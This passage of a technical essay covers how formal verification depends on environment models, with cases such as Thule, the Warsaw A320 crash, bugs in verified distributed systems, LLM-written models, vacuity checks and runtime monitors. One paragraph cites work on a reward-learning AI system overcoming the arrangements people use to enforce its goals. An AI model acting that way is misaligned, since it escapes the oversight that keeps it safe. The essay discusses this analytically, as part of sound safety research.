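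The verifier can weaken the claim by giving ranges instead of exact numbers. Seshia and colleagues recommend convex MDPs, in which the transition probabilities may lie anywhere in a given set. If the chance of a jump is between 0.0005 and 0.002, the risk of at least one meeting in a hundred crossings is between 4.9% and 18.1%, compared with 9.5% for the single figure of 0.001. Giving a range is more honest, but the verifier still needs a basis for choosing it.

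### Learning the model from observations

Automata learning builds a transition system from observed inputs and outputs. Its best-known algorithm, L*, which Dana Angluin published in 1987, learns through queries. Suppose the crossing has a signal with a push button. L* queries what the signal shows after particular sequences, such as "press, wait, wait". It groups the sequences after which the signal has responded identically in every test so far, and treats each group as a state. Once the groups form a complete machine, L* queries whether the machine is correct. If not, it receives a sequence on which the machine is wrong, uses it to split a group, and continues.

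If both kinds of question are answered truthfully, L* finds the smallest correct machine, and the number of questions grows polynomially with the number of states and the length of the counterexamples. In practice nobody can say whether the proposed machine is correct, so engineers run a large batch of tests instead, and the learned machine may contain errors that those tests miss.

Active learning works for a signal because an engineer can press the button, reset the device and repeat the experiment. The engineer can't reset a pedestrian, who may also behave differently the next day. Researchers have adapted L* to MDPs to handle randomness, and *Automata Learning* (2025) cites this work along with other methods for learning MDPs. However, an active learner still needs to choose the inputs to the system it is learning about.

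Passive learning builds a model using only recordings of behaviour. *Synthesizing Behavioural Models of Cyber-Physical Systems Using Automata Learning* (Ayoughi, Jodat et al., 2026) describes a standard method. The method first arranges the recordings in a tree, with one branch for each distinct history, so that the tree contains exactly the observed behaviour. It then merges compatible states with the same output, which makes the model smaller and more general.

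Two short recordings of the person might read AWAY, AWAY, NEAR, AWAY and AWAY, NEAR, IN, NEAR. They share a starting point, so the tree has seven nodes. Merging all nodes with the same position leaves three states and five moves. The learned model permits runs that nobody recorded, such as a person stepping in and out of the crossing forever. It also lacks moves that people certainly make, such as standing still at the kerb, and it has no move from AWAY to IN only because no cyclist came past during the recordings. A learned model like this one is therefore neither an over-approximation nor an under-approximation, so a "yes" from the checker does not by itself show that the property holds on the street.

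Estimating an MDP from logs has the same weakness. The usual method is to count, so if 10 of 10,000 recorded moves from AWAY end in IN, the estimate is 0.001. If the true probability is 0.001 but the log contains only 500 moves from AWAY, there is a 61% chance that none of them end in IN. In that case the estimate is zero and the checker treats a rare event as impossible, though error bounds can correct for this. Recordings made before the robot arrives also don't show how people react to it. They may step out more readily in front of a machine that they expect to stop.

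Modellers also have to turn measurements into symbols. AWAY, NEAR and IN divide a continuous distance into ranges, and badly chosen boundaries can hide important behaviour. Ayoughi and colleagues automate this step with MELA, which uses decision trees to place the boundaries where they best separate the system's states. For an intrusion detector in a commercial router, it divided the number of network flows at 454 and 3,500. In tests on this detector and an autopilot benchmark, MELA's models had on average 49.20% fewer states and transitions than models with boundaries chosen by experts, and 41.71% higher accuracy on unseen runs. These results suggest that expert intuition about where to divide a measurement can be a significant source of error. However, the models describe the detector and the autopilot, with a simulator supplying their surroundings, so the results don't show how well MELA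 would model an environment such as a street.

*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that an agent should keep learning a model of its environment while it operates, in a form that a verifier can analyse. It cites methods that learn models with a measurable abstraction error, the discrepancy between the simplified model and the detailed one. The paper outlines a research programme rather than a finished system.

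### Scenario languages

The models described so far do not represent what a camera would see. So for a car or a robot with learned perception, engineers often describe the environment in a scenario language and generate the details in a simulator. The best-known scenario language is Scenic, often used with the driving simulator CARLA. A Scenic program for the crossing might place a pedestrian 3 to 20 metres from the kerb, draw a walking speed from a distribution, and vary the weather. Each run of the program produces one concrete scene, and the simulator generates its images, motion and timing.

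This covers much more of the physical situation than three positions do, but a simulator runs samples and cannot search every reachable state. If each run has a one in a thousand chance of ending in a collision, a thousand independent runs will include no collisions 37% of the time. A Scenic program therefore defines an environment model precisely, but the model can still be too large to check exhaustively. *ScenicProver* (2025) addresses this limitation with a framework for compositional probabilistic verification, which combines results about parts of a system that has learned components.

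### Models written by language models

All the hand-written approaches need someone who knows both the domain and the formal language. Since about 2023, researchers have tried to get language models to write the formal model from a plain English description. The results depend heavily on the test's criterion for success.

The weakest test of a model of the environment is whether it runs. In *Text2World* (2025), Hu, Chen and colleagues asked language models to write planning domains, which list the preconditions and effects of each action. GPT-4o-mini produced a valid file for 48.5% of the 101 test domains, and for 72.3% after three rounds of correction. In a later benchmark, *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026), Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues included stronger systems such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Five language models each formalised nine simple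 games three times, and 134 of the 135 results passed a strict mechanical audit.

Language models have done worse with less common formal languages. *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (Bisharat, Ortiz and colleagues, 2026) tested TLA+, a language that companies such as Amazon use to verify distributed systems. Across 25 open-weight models, at most 26.6% of the attempts parsed and 8.6% passed the model checker. These are averages, and the best single model passed on 53.8% of the test cases. All the passes came from one of the four ways of prompting, and the other three scored zero because of errors such as missing modules and directory conflicts. The study also tested five proprietary models, but with only one type of prompt, and newer models have since replaced them. The 8.6% figure is therefore a poor guide to what current systems can do. *SysMoBench* (2025) found that leading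 models could formalise a small component such as a lock but struggled with a large protocol.

A model that runs may still describe the wrong situation. When Djaffal and colleagues compared the 134 valid games with reference models written by people, only 28 matched exactly. The mean F1 score, which combines the share of the reference that the output reproduces (coverage) with the share of the output that the reference supports (precision), was 0.366. On the games, the main error was added structure. For example, Claude Opus 5 turned one compact bidding game into 101 states, with bid amounts that the description had explicitly ruled out. On open-ended situations such as the allocation of scarce resources, most of what four of the five language models wrote was relevant (precision of 0.77 to 0.86), but they left a great deal out (coverage of 0.21 to 0.38).

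F1 penalises additions and omissions equally, but omissions are worse for verification. An extra move mostly wastes time on false alarms, while a missing one can yield a false proof, so the pattern on open-ended situations is the more dangerous one. Missing structure can itself cause either problem. Hu and colleagues found that most errors in their planning domains were missing preconditions or effects, and that the best model scored below 60% on both. A missing precondition allows an action in too many situations, which tends to over-approximate the environment's behaviour, whereas a missing effect can hide the harm that the action does.

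These scores probably understate the quality of some models. As Djaffal and colleagues acknowledge, a situation may have several reasonable formalisations, and their comparison penalises a model merely for splitting one state into two. It also looks only three steps ahead. The instability is harder to excuse. With identical prompts, only 4 of the 45 pairings of language model and game matched the reference in all three attempts. In another set of scenarios, adding the name of a country changed the structure for most of the language models. One produced an 8-state model for India and a 16-state model for the United States from otherwise identical descriptions. Both run without errors, but at least one probably gives a verifier the wrong set of reachable states.

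The most encouraging result comes from testing whether the model is useful. In *PDDLCoder* (Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes a planning domain, runs a planner on it, inspects the result and revises the domain. The final plans worked in a separate simulator for 89.6% of 106 problems, compared with at most 45.3% for earlier methods of this kind. But a working plan tests only one path through the model, and a safety proof depends on all of them. For example, "wait until the person is AWAY, then cross" is a good plan whether or not the model includes cyclists. Accordingly, Laule and colleagues do not claim that their domains are equivalent to the originals.

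Machine-written Scenic programs are least accurate about moving objects, the part a safety check needs most. *Chat2Scenic* (Gao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) collected 123 descriptions from crash data, United Nations vehicle regulations and a driving benchmark. In its best configuration, 76.42% of the generated programs ran. Human evaluators scored how well the running programs matched the descriptions, and the end-to-end accuracy, which combines both measures, was 58.17%. Road layout scored 90.65%, but moving objects scored only 58.16%. An older method from *David vs. Goliath* (Bauerfeind, Salarpour and colleagues, 2025) produced running programs for 16.26% of the same descriptions with the same language model, so the technique is improving quickly. *ScenicRules* (2026) also reports that its generated programs mostly follow Scenic's syntax, with the remaining errors in spatial relations and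 complex behaviour.

People still have to check the drafts. *Formal Modeling in Software Engineering with LLMs* (2026) reviews seven studies that generate models for model checking, and in one of them the researchers corrected the models by hand before running the checker. Part of this work can be done by comparing the drafts with recordings. *Generating Symbolic World Models via Test-time Scaling of Large Language Models* (2025) describes two systems, GIF-MCTS and WorldCoder, in which a language model writes the environment as a Python program and then revises it wherever its predictions disagree with recorded runs. At the crossing, this method would correct a draft in which people never stand still at the kerb if a recording showed someone doing so, but it would not add cyclists if none had been recorded.

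## How a correct proof fails in use when the environment model is wrong

A model checker can prove that the crossing is safe if nobody gets from AWAY to IN in one step. That assumption is about how cyclists behave, so the verifier has to check it by some means other than proof.

The verifier can derive the assumption from the width of the NEAR strip and a limit on how fast people approach, but this derivation also depends on a claim about the street. However many derivations the verifier adds, the proof still depends on something that somebody measured, looked up or took for granted.

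The terms used in the model raise the same difficulty. The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a glossary for a software course, defines a "designation" as an informal description of what a basic formal term means in the environment. For the crossing, a designation might read "NEAR: a person is in the street, within 12 metres of the crossing". The checker uses only the symbol NEAR, not the description. People have to decide whether a passenger opening the door of a parked car counts as NEAR, and the camera may classify the passenger differently.

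### Domain knowledge, specification and requirement

The glossary takes its definitions from Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson, who published a general scheme in 1997 in *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering*. (Requirements engineering is the part of software engineering that works out what a system should achieve.) Their scheme has the form

K, S ⊢ R

which reads: domain knowledge K and specification S together entail requirement R. Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023), in *A reference model for requirements engineering*, teach it to students as the Zave–Jackson Validation Formula.

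*The meaning of requirements* (Jackson 1997) defines a requirement as a condition over phenomena of the environment, the world outside the machine. Zave summarises the paper as saying that, for requirements, the environment is "the only thing". The specification gives a programmer enough information to build the machine "without further environment knowledge". K links the specification to the requirement because it describes what is true of the environment whatever the machine does.

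For the crossing, R requires that the robot is never on the crossing while a person is in it. S requires that the program sends "go" to the motors only when the sensor input reads AWAY. K has to contain the remaining assumptions: the sensor reads AWAY only when the person is AWAY, nobody gets from AWAY to IN in one step, and the robot is across one step after "go".

This is close to Wing's E, M ⊨ P, with K in place of E and R in place of P. The main difference is where the machine ends. If the machine is the robot's computer, the camera and the wheels belong to the environment, and their behaviour has to appear in K. In the first model of the crossing, that behaviour was part of M, where a reader could easily overlook it.

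The pedestrian may come to harm because the program violates S, because K and S don't entail R, or because K is false. Verification can rule out the first two causes. If K is false, the entailment is still valid, but it doesn't show that R holds on this street.

### Smith's argument

*The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985), presented at a symposium on unintentional nuclear war, made a broader case. On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large number of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. Its radar signals were reflecting off the rising moon, which the designers had not predicted. The people who assessed the alarm did not believe it, partly because the system was new and Khrushchev was in New York at the time.

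Smith argues that a proof of correctness would not have prevented the alarm. A designer starts with a model of the world and writes both the specification and the program in its terms. The proof shows that any system that obeys the program will satisfy the specification, so it relates two descriptions that share a model. If the model omits the moon, so do both descriptions, and the proof still holds. Smith wants computer scientists to call the result "relative consistency" and stop using the word "correctness".

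Smith pictures the program, the model and the world in a row. Logicians have a precise theory of how the program relates to the model, but nobody has such a theory of how the model relates to the world. Simulation doesn't help, because a simulator also runs on a model. He doesn't think more careful designers would solve the problem either. A model has to leave things out to be usable, but a system that lands aircraft or administers drugs acts in the real world, including the parts its model omits.

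The specification can also fail to capture what its author wanted. Smith's example is a program that is given a number C and must find A and B such that A × B = C. A provably correct program may answer 1 and 14 when C is 14, or −1 and −14 if the author then forbids 1. This error is in P rather than E, but the proof cannot reveal it either.

Some of Smith's evidence is out of date. In 1985, verifiers could handle programs of up to several hundred lines, and they have since verified an operating-system kernel and a compiler. But the argument doesn't depend on program length. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson writes in a later column, quoted by the blogger egdaylight, that formal verification "can show only the consistency of two formal models".

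### Stated and unstated assumptions

Defenders of verification usually reply that an unverified system depends on its environment just as much, but nobody has written down how. Suppose an engineer tunes a robot by trial and error until the near misses stop. The robot still relies on a limit on how fast people approach, but nobody has stated that limit, so nobody can object to it. Once a verifier writes it down, a traffic engineer can dispute or test it.

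Smith concedes much of this, saying that attempting a proof typically forces people to spell out the model very explicitly, and that they often find bugs on the way.

The reply is correct but incomplete, because a proof attempt reveals only assumptions about variables in the model. If the model doesn't include ice, no counterexample will show the robot sliding on it, so the person doing the verification has to think of such assumptions unaided.

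### Warsaw, 1993

Aircraft designers face a problem much like the robot's. After landing, an airliner slows down with the help of ground spoilers (panels on the wings that reduce lift) and reverse thrust, both of which would be dangerous in the air. The control system therefore has to infer from indirect signs whether the aircraft is on the runway.

*Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw, 1994) describes how the A320 detected that it had landed. The spoilers extended if the shock absorbers of both main landing gears were compressed, or if the wheels on both sides were turning at more than 72 knots. Reverse thrust required both shock absorbers to be compressed, which took a load of at least 6,300 kg on each. The wheel brakes had a separate condition based on wheel speed.

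Lufthansa flight 2904 landed in Warsaw on 14 September 1993 in heavy rain, with 70 people on board. Other crews had reported sudden changes of wind, so the pilots approached about 20 knots faster than normal and banked slightly to the right against the crosswind. The right wheels touched down 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway. The wings were still producing enough lift to keep weight off the left wheels, and the left gear did not register contact until nine seconds and 755 metres later. The spoilers and reverse thrust came on then, and the wheel brakes about four seconds afterwards. The tyres were probably aquaplaning, or skimming over a film of water, from the beginning. The aircraft left the end of the runway at 72 knots and hit an embankment. One pilot and one passenger died.

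In Zave and Jackson's terms, the requirement R is that the spoilers extend promptly once the aircraft is on the runway and the pilots have selected them. The specification S is that they extend when the pilots have selected them and either both shock absorbers are compressed or both sets of wheels have spun up. Meeting S guarantees R only given the domain knowledge K that an aircraft on the runway soon meets one of those two conditions. K was false for a fast, light, slightly banked touchdown on a wet runway.

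The rule relies on the converse assumption, that an aircraft with both shock absorbers compressed is on the ground, to prevent reverse thrust in the air, and that assumption caused no trouble. A rule that accepted one compressed shock absorber would have released the spoilers nine seconds earlier at Warsaw, but it could also release them when a wheel briefly touches the runway during a bounce.

The Warsaw accident is an example of a false domain assumption rather than a failed formal proof, and the assumption was not its only cause. The Main Commission also writes that the crew overlooked a cockpit display showing a tailwind above the permitted limit and tried to brake when they should have taken off again.

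### Sixteen bugs in verified systems

A more direct test is to look for failures in systems that do have proofs. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, whose servers keep copies of the same data consistent. Their developers had mostly used theorem provers rather than model checkers, but the proofs depend on assumptions about the network and the operating system in the same way. The study took more than eight months of reading code and testing, and found 16 bugs:

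| Where the bug was | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shim layer, which connects the verified code to the network and the disk | 11 | Verdi's server deleted its old saved state before safely writing the new one, so a crash in between lost data |
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification did not require the server to carry out each request only once |
| Verification tools | 3 | A build tool for IronFleet reported programs as verified when the prover had crashed |
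| Distributed protocols | 0 | |

The last row is good evidence for verification. Fonseca and colleagues searched specifically for protocol bugs, which are common in this kind of software. They found 12 when they sampled a year of bug reports for four widely used unverified systems. They warn against comparing the total numbers of bugs, because the unverified systems are much larger and have far more users. Three prototypes are a small sample, but the results suggest that the proofs removed the errors they covered and that the remaining errors were just outside that coverage.

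Chapar's algorithm assumes a reliable network, but its servers exchange updates over UDP, an internet protocol that may lose a packet or deliver it twice. In a test that exposed the resulting bug, one user stores "NA" and then replaces it with "Request". A second user reads "Request" and stores "Reply". The network then delivers the "NA" update again, and a server applies it. A third user now sees a reply to a request that doesn't seem to exist, an inconsistency of the kind Chapar's proof excludes. The developers answered that the guarantee holds if the communication properties stated in their model hold. They were right about the theorem, but UDP doesn't provide those properties.

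The study also supports the reply about stated assumptions. Because the verified code came with a description of what it expected from the shim layer, Fonseca and colleagues could test the shim layer separately. They wrote a tool that reorders and repeats packets, interrupts disk writes and produces spurious system errors. Together with some tests of the specification and the verifier, the tool detects 13 of the 16 bugs, including 10 of the 11 in the shim layer.

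The shim-layer bug that it missed came from an unstated assumption. If one of Verdi's servers fell more than 500,000 requests behind, another server called a recursive function to list the missing entries, ran out of stack memory and crashed. The function came from verified code, but the proof did not cover memory use.

The specification and tool bugs are less visible because they don't make the running server misbehave. To demonstrate the gap in IronFleet's specification, Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of the program so that it no longer filtered out repeated requests, and it still passed verification. IronFleet's developers knew about the gap and did not consider it a bug, because they understood the promised property differently. The faulty build tool would even accept a program that asserted "false".

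### An attack outside the security model

Cryptographers also prove that their protocols are secure, using an environment model that includes an attacker. They specify what the attacker can see and do, and prove that breaking the protocol within those limits would require solving a problem they believe to be hard. Degabriele, Paterson and Watson (2011) point out in *Provable Security in the Real World* that protocols can still be vulnerable to attacks that existing formal analyses do not cover.

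A well-known example is SSH, which administrators use to log in to remote computers. SSH sends data in packets and encrypts each packet's length and contents together. Earlier proofs modelled the receiver as handling each encrypted packet all at once. In practice, data arrives in pieces, so the receiver decrypts the first block to learn the length, waits for that many bytes, and only then checks whether the packet is genuine.

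In 2009, Paterson, Watson and Martin Albrecht showed how to exploit this waiting. The attacker copies an encrypted block from earlier traffic, sends it as the start of a new packet, and adds further bytes a few at a time. When the receiver reports an error, the attacker learns how many bytes it was waiting for. That number is the value the receiver read from the length field, and it reveals part of the copied block's original contents. Each attempt had only a small chance of success, but under the proofs' assumptions such leaks were impossible. Paterson and Watson later added piecewise delivery to the model and proved a different version of SSH secure against such an attacker.

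In the abstract of a talk on such proofs, Menezes says it is often hard to assess what they mean in practice, for instance when their assumptions are contrived. He says old-fashioned attempts to break the protocol and sound engineering play an important role.

### Five kinds of error

These failures don't all have the same cause, and a precaution against one may do nothing about another. An environment model can be wrong in at least five ways:

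| Error in the environment model | At the crossing | Case |
|---|---|---|
| A missing variable | Ice keeps the robot on the crossing for a second step | The moon at Thule |
| A wrong dynamic: the variable is there but changes differently | A cyclist gets from AWAY to IN in one step | A tractor that Smith saw stranded halfway over a junction, because it was slower than the traffic lights allowed for |
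| An interface mismatch: a signal or message doesn't behave as the proof assumes | The camera's report is one step old when the robot acts on it | Repeated packets in Chapar, piecewise delivery in SSH |
| Contradictory assumptions | Two rules about people at the kerb that cannot both hold | None of the cases above |
| An environment that the agent itself alters | People walk into the road to get around the waiting robot | None of the cases above |

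The categories overlap. At Warsaw there was an interface mismatch, since the signals did not mean what the control logic was designed to assume, but the mismatch arose because the design did not account for standing water or leftover lift.

Over-approximating the environment protects against a wrong dynamic, and also against an interface mismatch if the verifier lets messages arrive late, twice or not at all. It doesn't help when the model is missing a variable. Thule's designers could have allowed for every possible missile movement in their model and still left out the moon.

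Contradictory assumptions tend to come from the opposite habit of adding restrictions to remove false alarms, because a verifier may eventually add two that conflict. Suppose one engineer, to be cautious, writes that a person who is NEAR is always IN at the next step. Another, to be realistic, writes that a person who is NEAR always stays there for at least one more step. Together, these assumptions leave NEAR with no permitted next step. A run is endless by definition, so no run can pass through NEAR. Since people reach IN only through NEAR, the person stays AWAY forever in every remaining run. All eight of the robot's rules now satisfy the invariance property, even the rule of starting regardless of what the sensor reports.

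Such a proof holds only because there is no run that could violate the property, and logicians call it vacuous. Some model checkers warn about states without a next step, but the same conflict is harder to notice when it is spread over a long list of temporal formulas. The model checker reports the same "yes" for a vacuous proof as for a real one, but the verifier can expose the problem by checking a claim that ought to fail, such as "the person is never NEAR". The closest example in the study by Fonseca and colleagues is a test in Chapar that was meant to check that a photo had arrived before the post announcing it. By mistake, it checked that the post was not empty, at a point where the program had already established this, so the test could never fail. In this case the fault was in the property and not in the environment.

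For adaptive systems, the most important modelling error is ignoring the agent's effect on its environment. In the product of the two models, the person's permitted moves depend only on where the person is, not on what the robot does. That may be accurate when the verifier records the traffic. But if obeying its rule then makes the robot spend much of its time waiting on a narrow pavement, people will step into the road to get past it. Some will do so straight from a position that the model calls AWAY, which makes the model's assumption about their moves false.

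A learning agent might break an assumption more systematically, because its training rewards whatever works. In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) discuss this for hypothetical systems with general human-level intelligence that learn from rewards. People would have to arrange the environment so that the system gets no reward unless it meets human goals. Sotala and Yampolskiy argue that the system stays safe only as long as people can enforce this arrangement. A proof that assumed this arrangement would no longer apply once the system could overcome it.

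Learning can also increase the damage from a false assumption without changing the environment. Suppose that people do jump from AWAY to IN once in a thousand steps. A robot that starts crossing at every third opportunity makes 100 crossings in 300 opportunities, with the 9.5% risk of a meeting calculated earlier. If it learns to take every opportunity, it makes 300 crossings and the risk rises to 25.9%. The original proof covers both behaviours, so it gives no reason for a new check.

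## Testing, bounding and monitoring the environment model

Nobody can prove that cyclists will respect the crossing robot's limit on approach speed, but a verifier has several ways to find out if they don't. Some need only a model checker, some need recordings of the street, and some run on the robot while it works. It makes sense to use them in that order, because the early ones take little effort and can make the rest unnecessary.

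### Checking that the proof is not empty

The verifier can test the assumptions alone before adding the robot. The model checker checks whether the person can reach AWAY, NEAR and IN, and whether an endless run continues from each. The two contradictory rules about people at the kerb immediately fail this test. *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity* develops the same idea for lists of temporal formulas about a system that has not been built yet.

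When a model checker reports that a property holds, the verifier should check whether it holds only vacuously, meaning that some part of the formula makes no difference to the result. The standard example is "every request eventually gets an acknowledgement", which holds in any system that never issues a request. According to *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010), engineers at IBM's Haifa laboratory found that about 20% of specifications passed vacuously in the first runs on a new hardware design. In their experience, such a pass always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the environment.

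The simplest test replaces one part of the formula at a time with a constant that makes the formula harder to satisfy, and runs the checker again. If the harder formula still holds, the replaced part was irrelevant. In □¬(CROSS ∧ IN), replacing CROSS with "true" gives □¬IN, "the person is never on the crossing", and replacing IN gives □¬CROSS, "the robot never crosses". Both ought to fail:

| Model of the person | Robot's rule | □¬(CROSS ∧ IN) | □¬IN | □¬CROSS |
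|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjacent positions only | Start when AWAY | Holds | Fails | Fails |
| Never steps onto the crossing | Start when AWAY | Holds | **Holds** | Fails |
| Two contradictory rules about NEAR | Start when AWAY | Holds | **Holds** | Fails |
| Adjacent positions only | Never start | Holds | Fails | **Holds** |

The vacuity check catches the quiet-night model in the second row, under which the robot passes whatever rule it follows. In the last row, the fault is in the robot instead, which is safe because it never leaves the kerb.

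A failed test is also useful, because the checker returns a counterexample to the harder formula. For □¬IN, the counterexample is a run in which the person goes from AWAY to NEAR to IN while the robot waits. Specialists call such a run an "interesting witness", since it shows the property holding in a situation where it could have failed. An engineer can judge from the run whether people on that street behave like this.

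According to *LASA* (2025), a paper on using language models to write security properties for chips, vacuity checking in theory takes at most about one ordinary check for each part of the formula. Ben-David, Copty and colleagues warn in *Vacuity in practice* that some definitions of vacuity take much more computation, and that verifiers do not regard every vacuity a tool finds as a problem, so a user may wait a long time for results of no interest. Even so, *Bounded Loops* (2026) describes vacuity checking as standard in commercial model checkers, and adds that there is no equivalent for the hand-written tests that decide whether an AI agent has finished a task.

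None of these checks reveals that the model omits the cyclist. The model in the first row has no move from AWAY to IN, but people still reach the crossing through NEAR, so every part of the formula affects the result and the proof passes.

### Checking that the environment is wide enough

A proof can also pass a vacuity check because the modelled environment does one interesting thing, even though the real environment does many. Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, describe this problem in software libraries, where the environment is whatever program calls the library.

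In OSS-Verify, a project by Anthropic and the firm Theorem, a language-model agent wrote machine-checked proofs for 239 entry points in 123 open-source libraries. To avoid writing specifications by hand, the project reused fuzz harnesses, which are small programs that feed random data into a library to try to make it crash. Each theorem states that the library and its harness never crash on any input smaller than 64 MB. A typical harness varies the data but makes one fixed series of calls.

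Lim and colleagues illustrate the consequence with a small library that opens a stream of data, reads from it and closes it. The reading function limits each request to the total length of the stream rather than to what is left. A client that reads 40 bytes twice from a 64-byte stream therefore gets 16 bytes from beyond the end. The fuzz harness reads only once, so the proof is correct but does not rule out this bug.

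Their remedy is a "verification harness", which translates its input into an arbitrary series of calls and skips any call that the library's rules forbid. The harness is an environment model that should admit every legal client and no illegal one. One language-model agent works out the rules from the code and documentation. Another expresses the ordering rules in temporal logic, for example that no read occurs before the first "open" or between a "close" and the next "open". A third writes the harness and improves it until it reaches every function and branch it should. The workflow uses spot checks and a language-model judge to find formulas that are wrong, irrelevant or vacuous. It then checks that the harness and the formulas agree, and people review the result.

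For 29 libraries, the new harnesses call 89.3% of the available functions on average, compared with 22.1% for the fuzz harnesses, and enforce 234 rules about the order of calls. Lim and colleagues left out two cryptographic libraries with more than 2,000 functions each, because a harness for them would be too large to review properly. The percentages count only functions and omit the more important part of the improvement, which is the orders and arguments with which the harness can call them.

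The harnesses are also harder to prove than the ones they replace, and nobody has proved them yet. A proof requires finding a condition that stays true after any number of calls, such as "the reading position never exceeds the length of the stream". Lim and colleagues published the harnesses as a challenge for others, and report that ordinary testing with them has already exposed new bugs.

Lim and colleagues' own example leaves out two legal uses. The rule allows a read of up to 64 bytes, the size of the buffer, and the original fuzz harness made a 64-byte read. The new harness computes the length as a remainder after division by 64, so it never requests more than 63 bytes. It also keeps only one stream open at a time, although Lim and colleagues list several open streams among the legal uses that fuzz harnesses miss. These are small omissions in a teaching example, but they mean that a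 proof about this harness would not cover every well-behaved client.

### Comparing the model with recordings

A street has no documentation, so the verifier has to compare the model of the person with recordings. If the model is nondeterministic, the verifier replays the recording and checks that the model permits each step. A single step from AWAY to IN refutes the assumption. If no such step appears, the strength of the evidence depends on how much the camera recorded.

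Suppose it recorded 3,000 independent steps that began with the person AWAY, and none of them ended with the person IN. At two seconds a step, that is 100 minutes of film. If the true probability of a jump is p, the chance of seeing no jump is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 0.001

Statisticians approximate this bound as 3/n, here 3/3,000. If p were higher, more than 95% of such recordings would contain at least one jump.

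The robot takes this risk of up to one in a thousand every time it crosses. Over 1,000 independent crossings, the chance of at least one collision could be as high as 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%, if every arrival in (CROSS, IN) counts as a collision. The recording can't rule out a risk this high, though p may be zero. To lower the same bound to a 1% risk over 1,000 crossings, the verifier would need about 298,000 steps without a jump, or almost seven days of film.

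The calculation also assumes that the recorded steps are independent. Cyclists ride in groups, however, and traffic at eight on a Monday morning differs from traffic on a Sunday evening. Another 300,000 steps recorded on Sunday evenings would make the bound look very tight but give the verifier almost no information about Monday mornings. A useful recording has to cover the hours and weather in which the robot will work, preferably with the robot present.

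### Replacing single probabilities with intervals

Instead of the counted estimate of zero, the verifier can enter the whole range that the recording allows, from 0 to 0.001.

An interval MDP is an MDP in which each transition has a lower bound l and an upper bound u in place of one probability. For each state s and action a, the set P(s, a) contains every probability distribution p over the next states s′ for which

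l(s, a, s′) ≤ p(s′) ≤ u(s, a, s′) for every s′, and Σ p(s′) = 1.

The worst case works like a game. At each step, the robot chooses an action, and then an imaginary opponent chooses the distribution in P(s, a) that is worst for the robot. Let Vₙ(s) be the probability of a collision within n steps from state s when both play as well as they can. It is 1 in every collision state. In the other states, V₀(s) = 0 and

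Vₙ₊₁(s) = min over actions a of [ max over p in P(s, a) of Σ p(s′) Vₙ(s′) ].

If the policy is fixed, the robot has no choices to make, so the minimum is unnecessary. If the verifier wants a guarantee for every action the robot is permitted to take, the minimum becomes another maximum. The same approach extends to robust strategies for groups of agents.

The opponent's choice is easy to compute. The checker gives each next state its lower bound, then assigns the remaining probability to the most dangerous states first, up to their upper bounds. Suppose a person who is AWAY stays there with probability between 0.85 and 0.95, moves to NEAR with between 0.05 and 0.15, and jumps to IN with between 0 and 0.001. The lower bounds add up to 0.90. Of the remaining 0.10, IN receives 0.001, its upper bound. If NEAR is the next most dangerous state, it receives the other 0.099, so the worst distribution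 is 0.85 for AWAY, 0.149 for NEAR and 0.001 for IN.

Intervals can change what the robot should do. Suppose it can also use a side crossing, where 9 of 30,000 recorded steps ended in a jump. The simple estimates of the jump probability are 0 for the main crossing and 0.0003 for the side crossing, so the best policy for an ordinary MDP uses the main crossing. The 95% upper bounds are about 0.001 and 0.0005, so the best worst-case policy for the interval MDP uses the side crossing, where jumps do happen but their probability is known more precisely.

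The opponent may pick a different distribution at every step, so the result also covers traffic that varies, as long as the probabilities always stay inside their intervals. An interval computed from a week's average may not contain the probability at the busiest times. Confidence that all the intervals are correct also falls as the model grows and needs more of them. With 20 independent intervals, each at 95% confidence, the chance that all are correct may be only 36%. Raising each to 99.75% gives at least 95% confidence in the whole set, but requires wider intervals or more footage.

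### One description for the proof and the monitor

The street can change after verification. A runtime monitor, a program that watches the running system and reports when a stated condition fails, can check the assumptions about the street while the robot works. The monitor must test the same assumptions that the proof used, and mismatches are easy to introduce if different engineers write the environment model and the monitor.

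*Recognising Assumption Violations in Autonomous Systems Verification* (Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues, 2018) proposed generating the environment model and a runtime monitor from one description. *Towards a Holistic Approach to Verification and Validation of Autonomous Cognitive Systems* (2021) developed the idea further. Both papers build on the model checker AJPF, which normally supplies an agent with every combination of perceptions. Ruling out some combinations makes the search smaller but introduces assumptions that could be false.

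The common description is a trace expression, a formula for the sequences of events that the environment may produce. An event is the appearance or disappearance of a belief, or an action by the agent. The formula can require events to occur in a certain order, allow alternatives, let separate sequences interleave in any way, or require several conditions to hold at once. After each event, the monitor replaces the formula with one that describes what may happen next. If the current formula doesn't permit an event, the monitor reports a violation.

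Trace expressions are hard to write, so the 2021 version adds a small language called EAASL. Here are the two constraints for a cruise control agent:

`when car believes driver_accelerates it believes safe`

`car believes driver_accelerates before believing at_speed_limit`

The first constraint removes 4 of the 16 combinations of the agent's four perceptions, those in which the driver accelerates when it is unsafe. The second constrains only order. Another type of constraint makes an action cause a belief. For example, after the command to open a rover's mast, the agent believes that the mast is open. A compiler turns the list of constraints into a trace expression and then into a Java environment for AJPF. The monitor uses the same trace expression.

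Ferrando and colleagues tested this on the cruise control agent and on a simulation of the Mars rover Curiosity that patrols four points and moves its mast and arm:

| Agent | Environment model | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | No constraints | 7,378 | 12 min 7 s |
| Cruise control | Two constraints | 2,947 | 4 min 33 s |
| Rover | No constraints | Ran out of memory | – |
| Rover | Nine constraints | 10,438 | 51 s |

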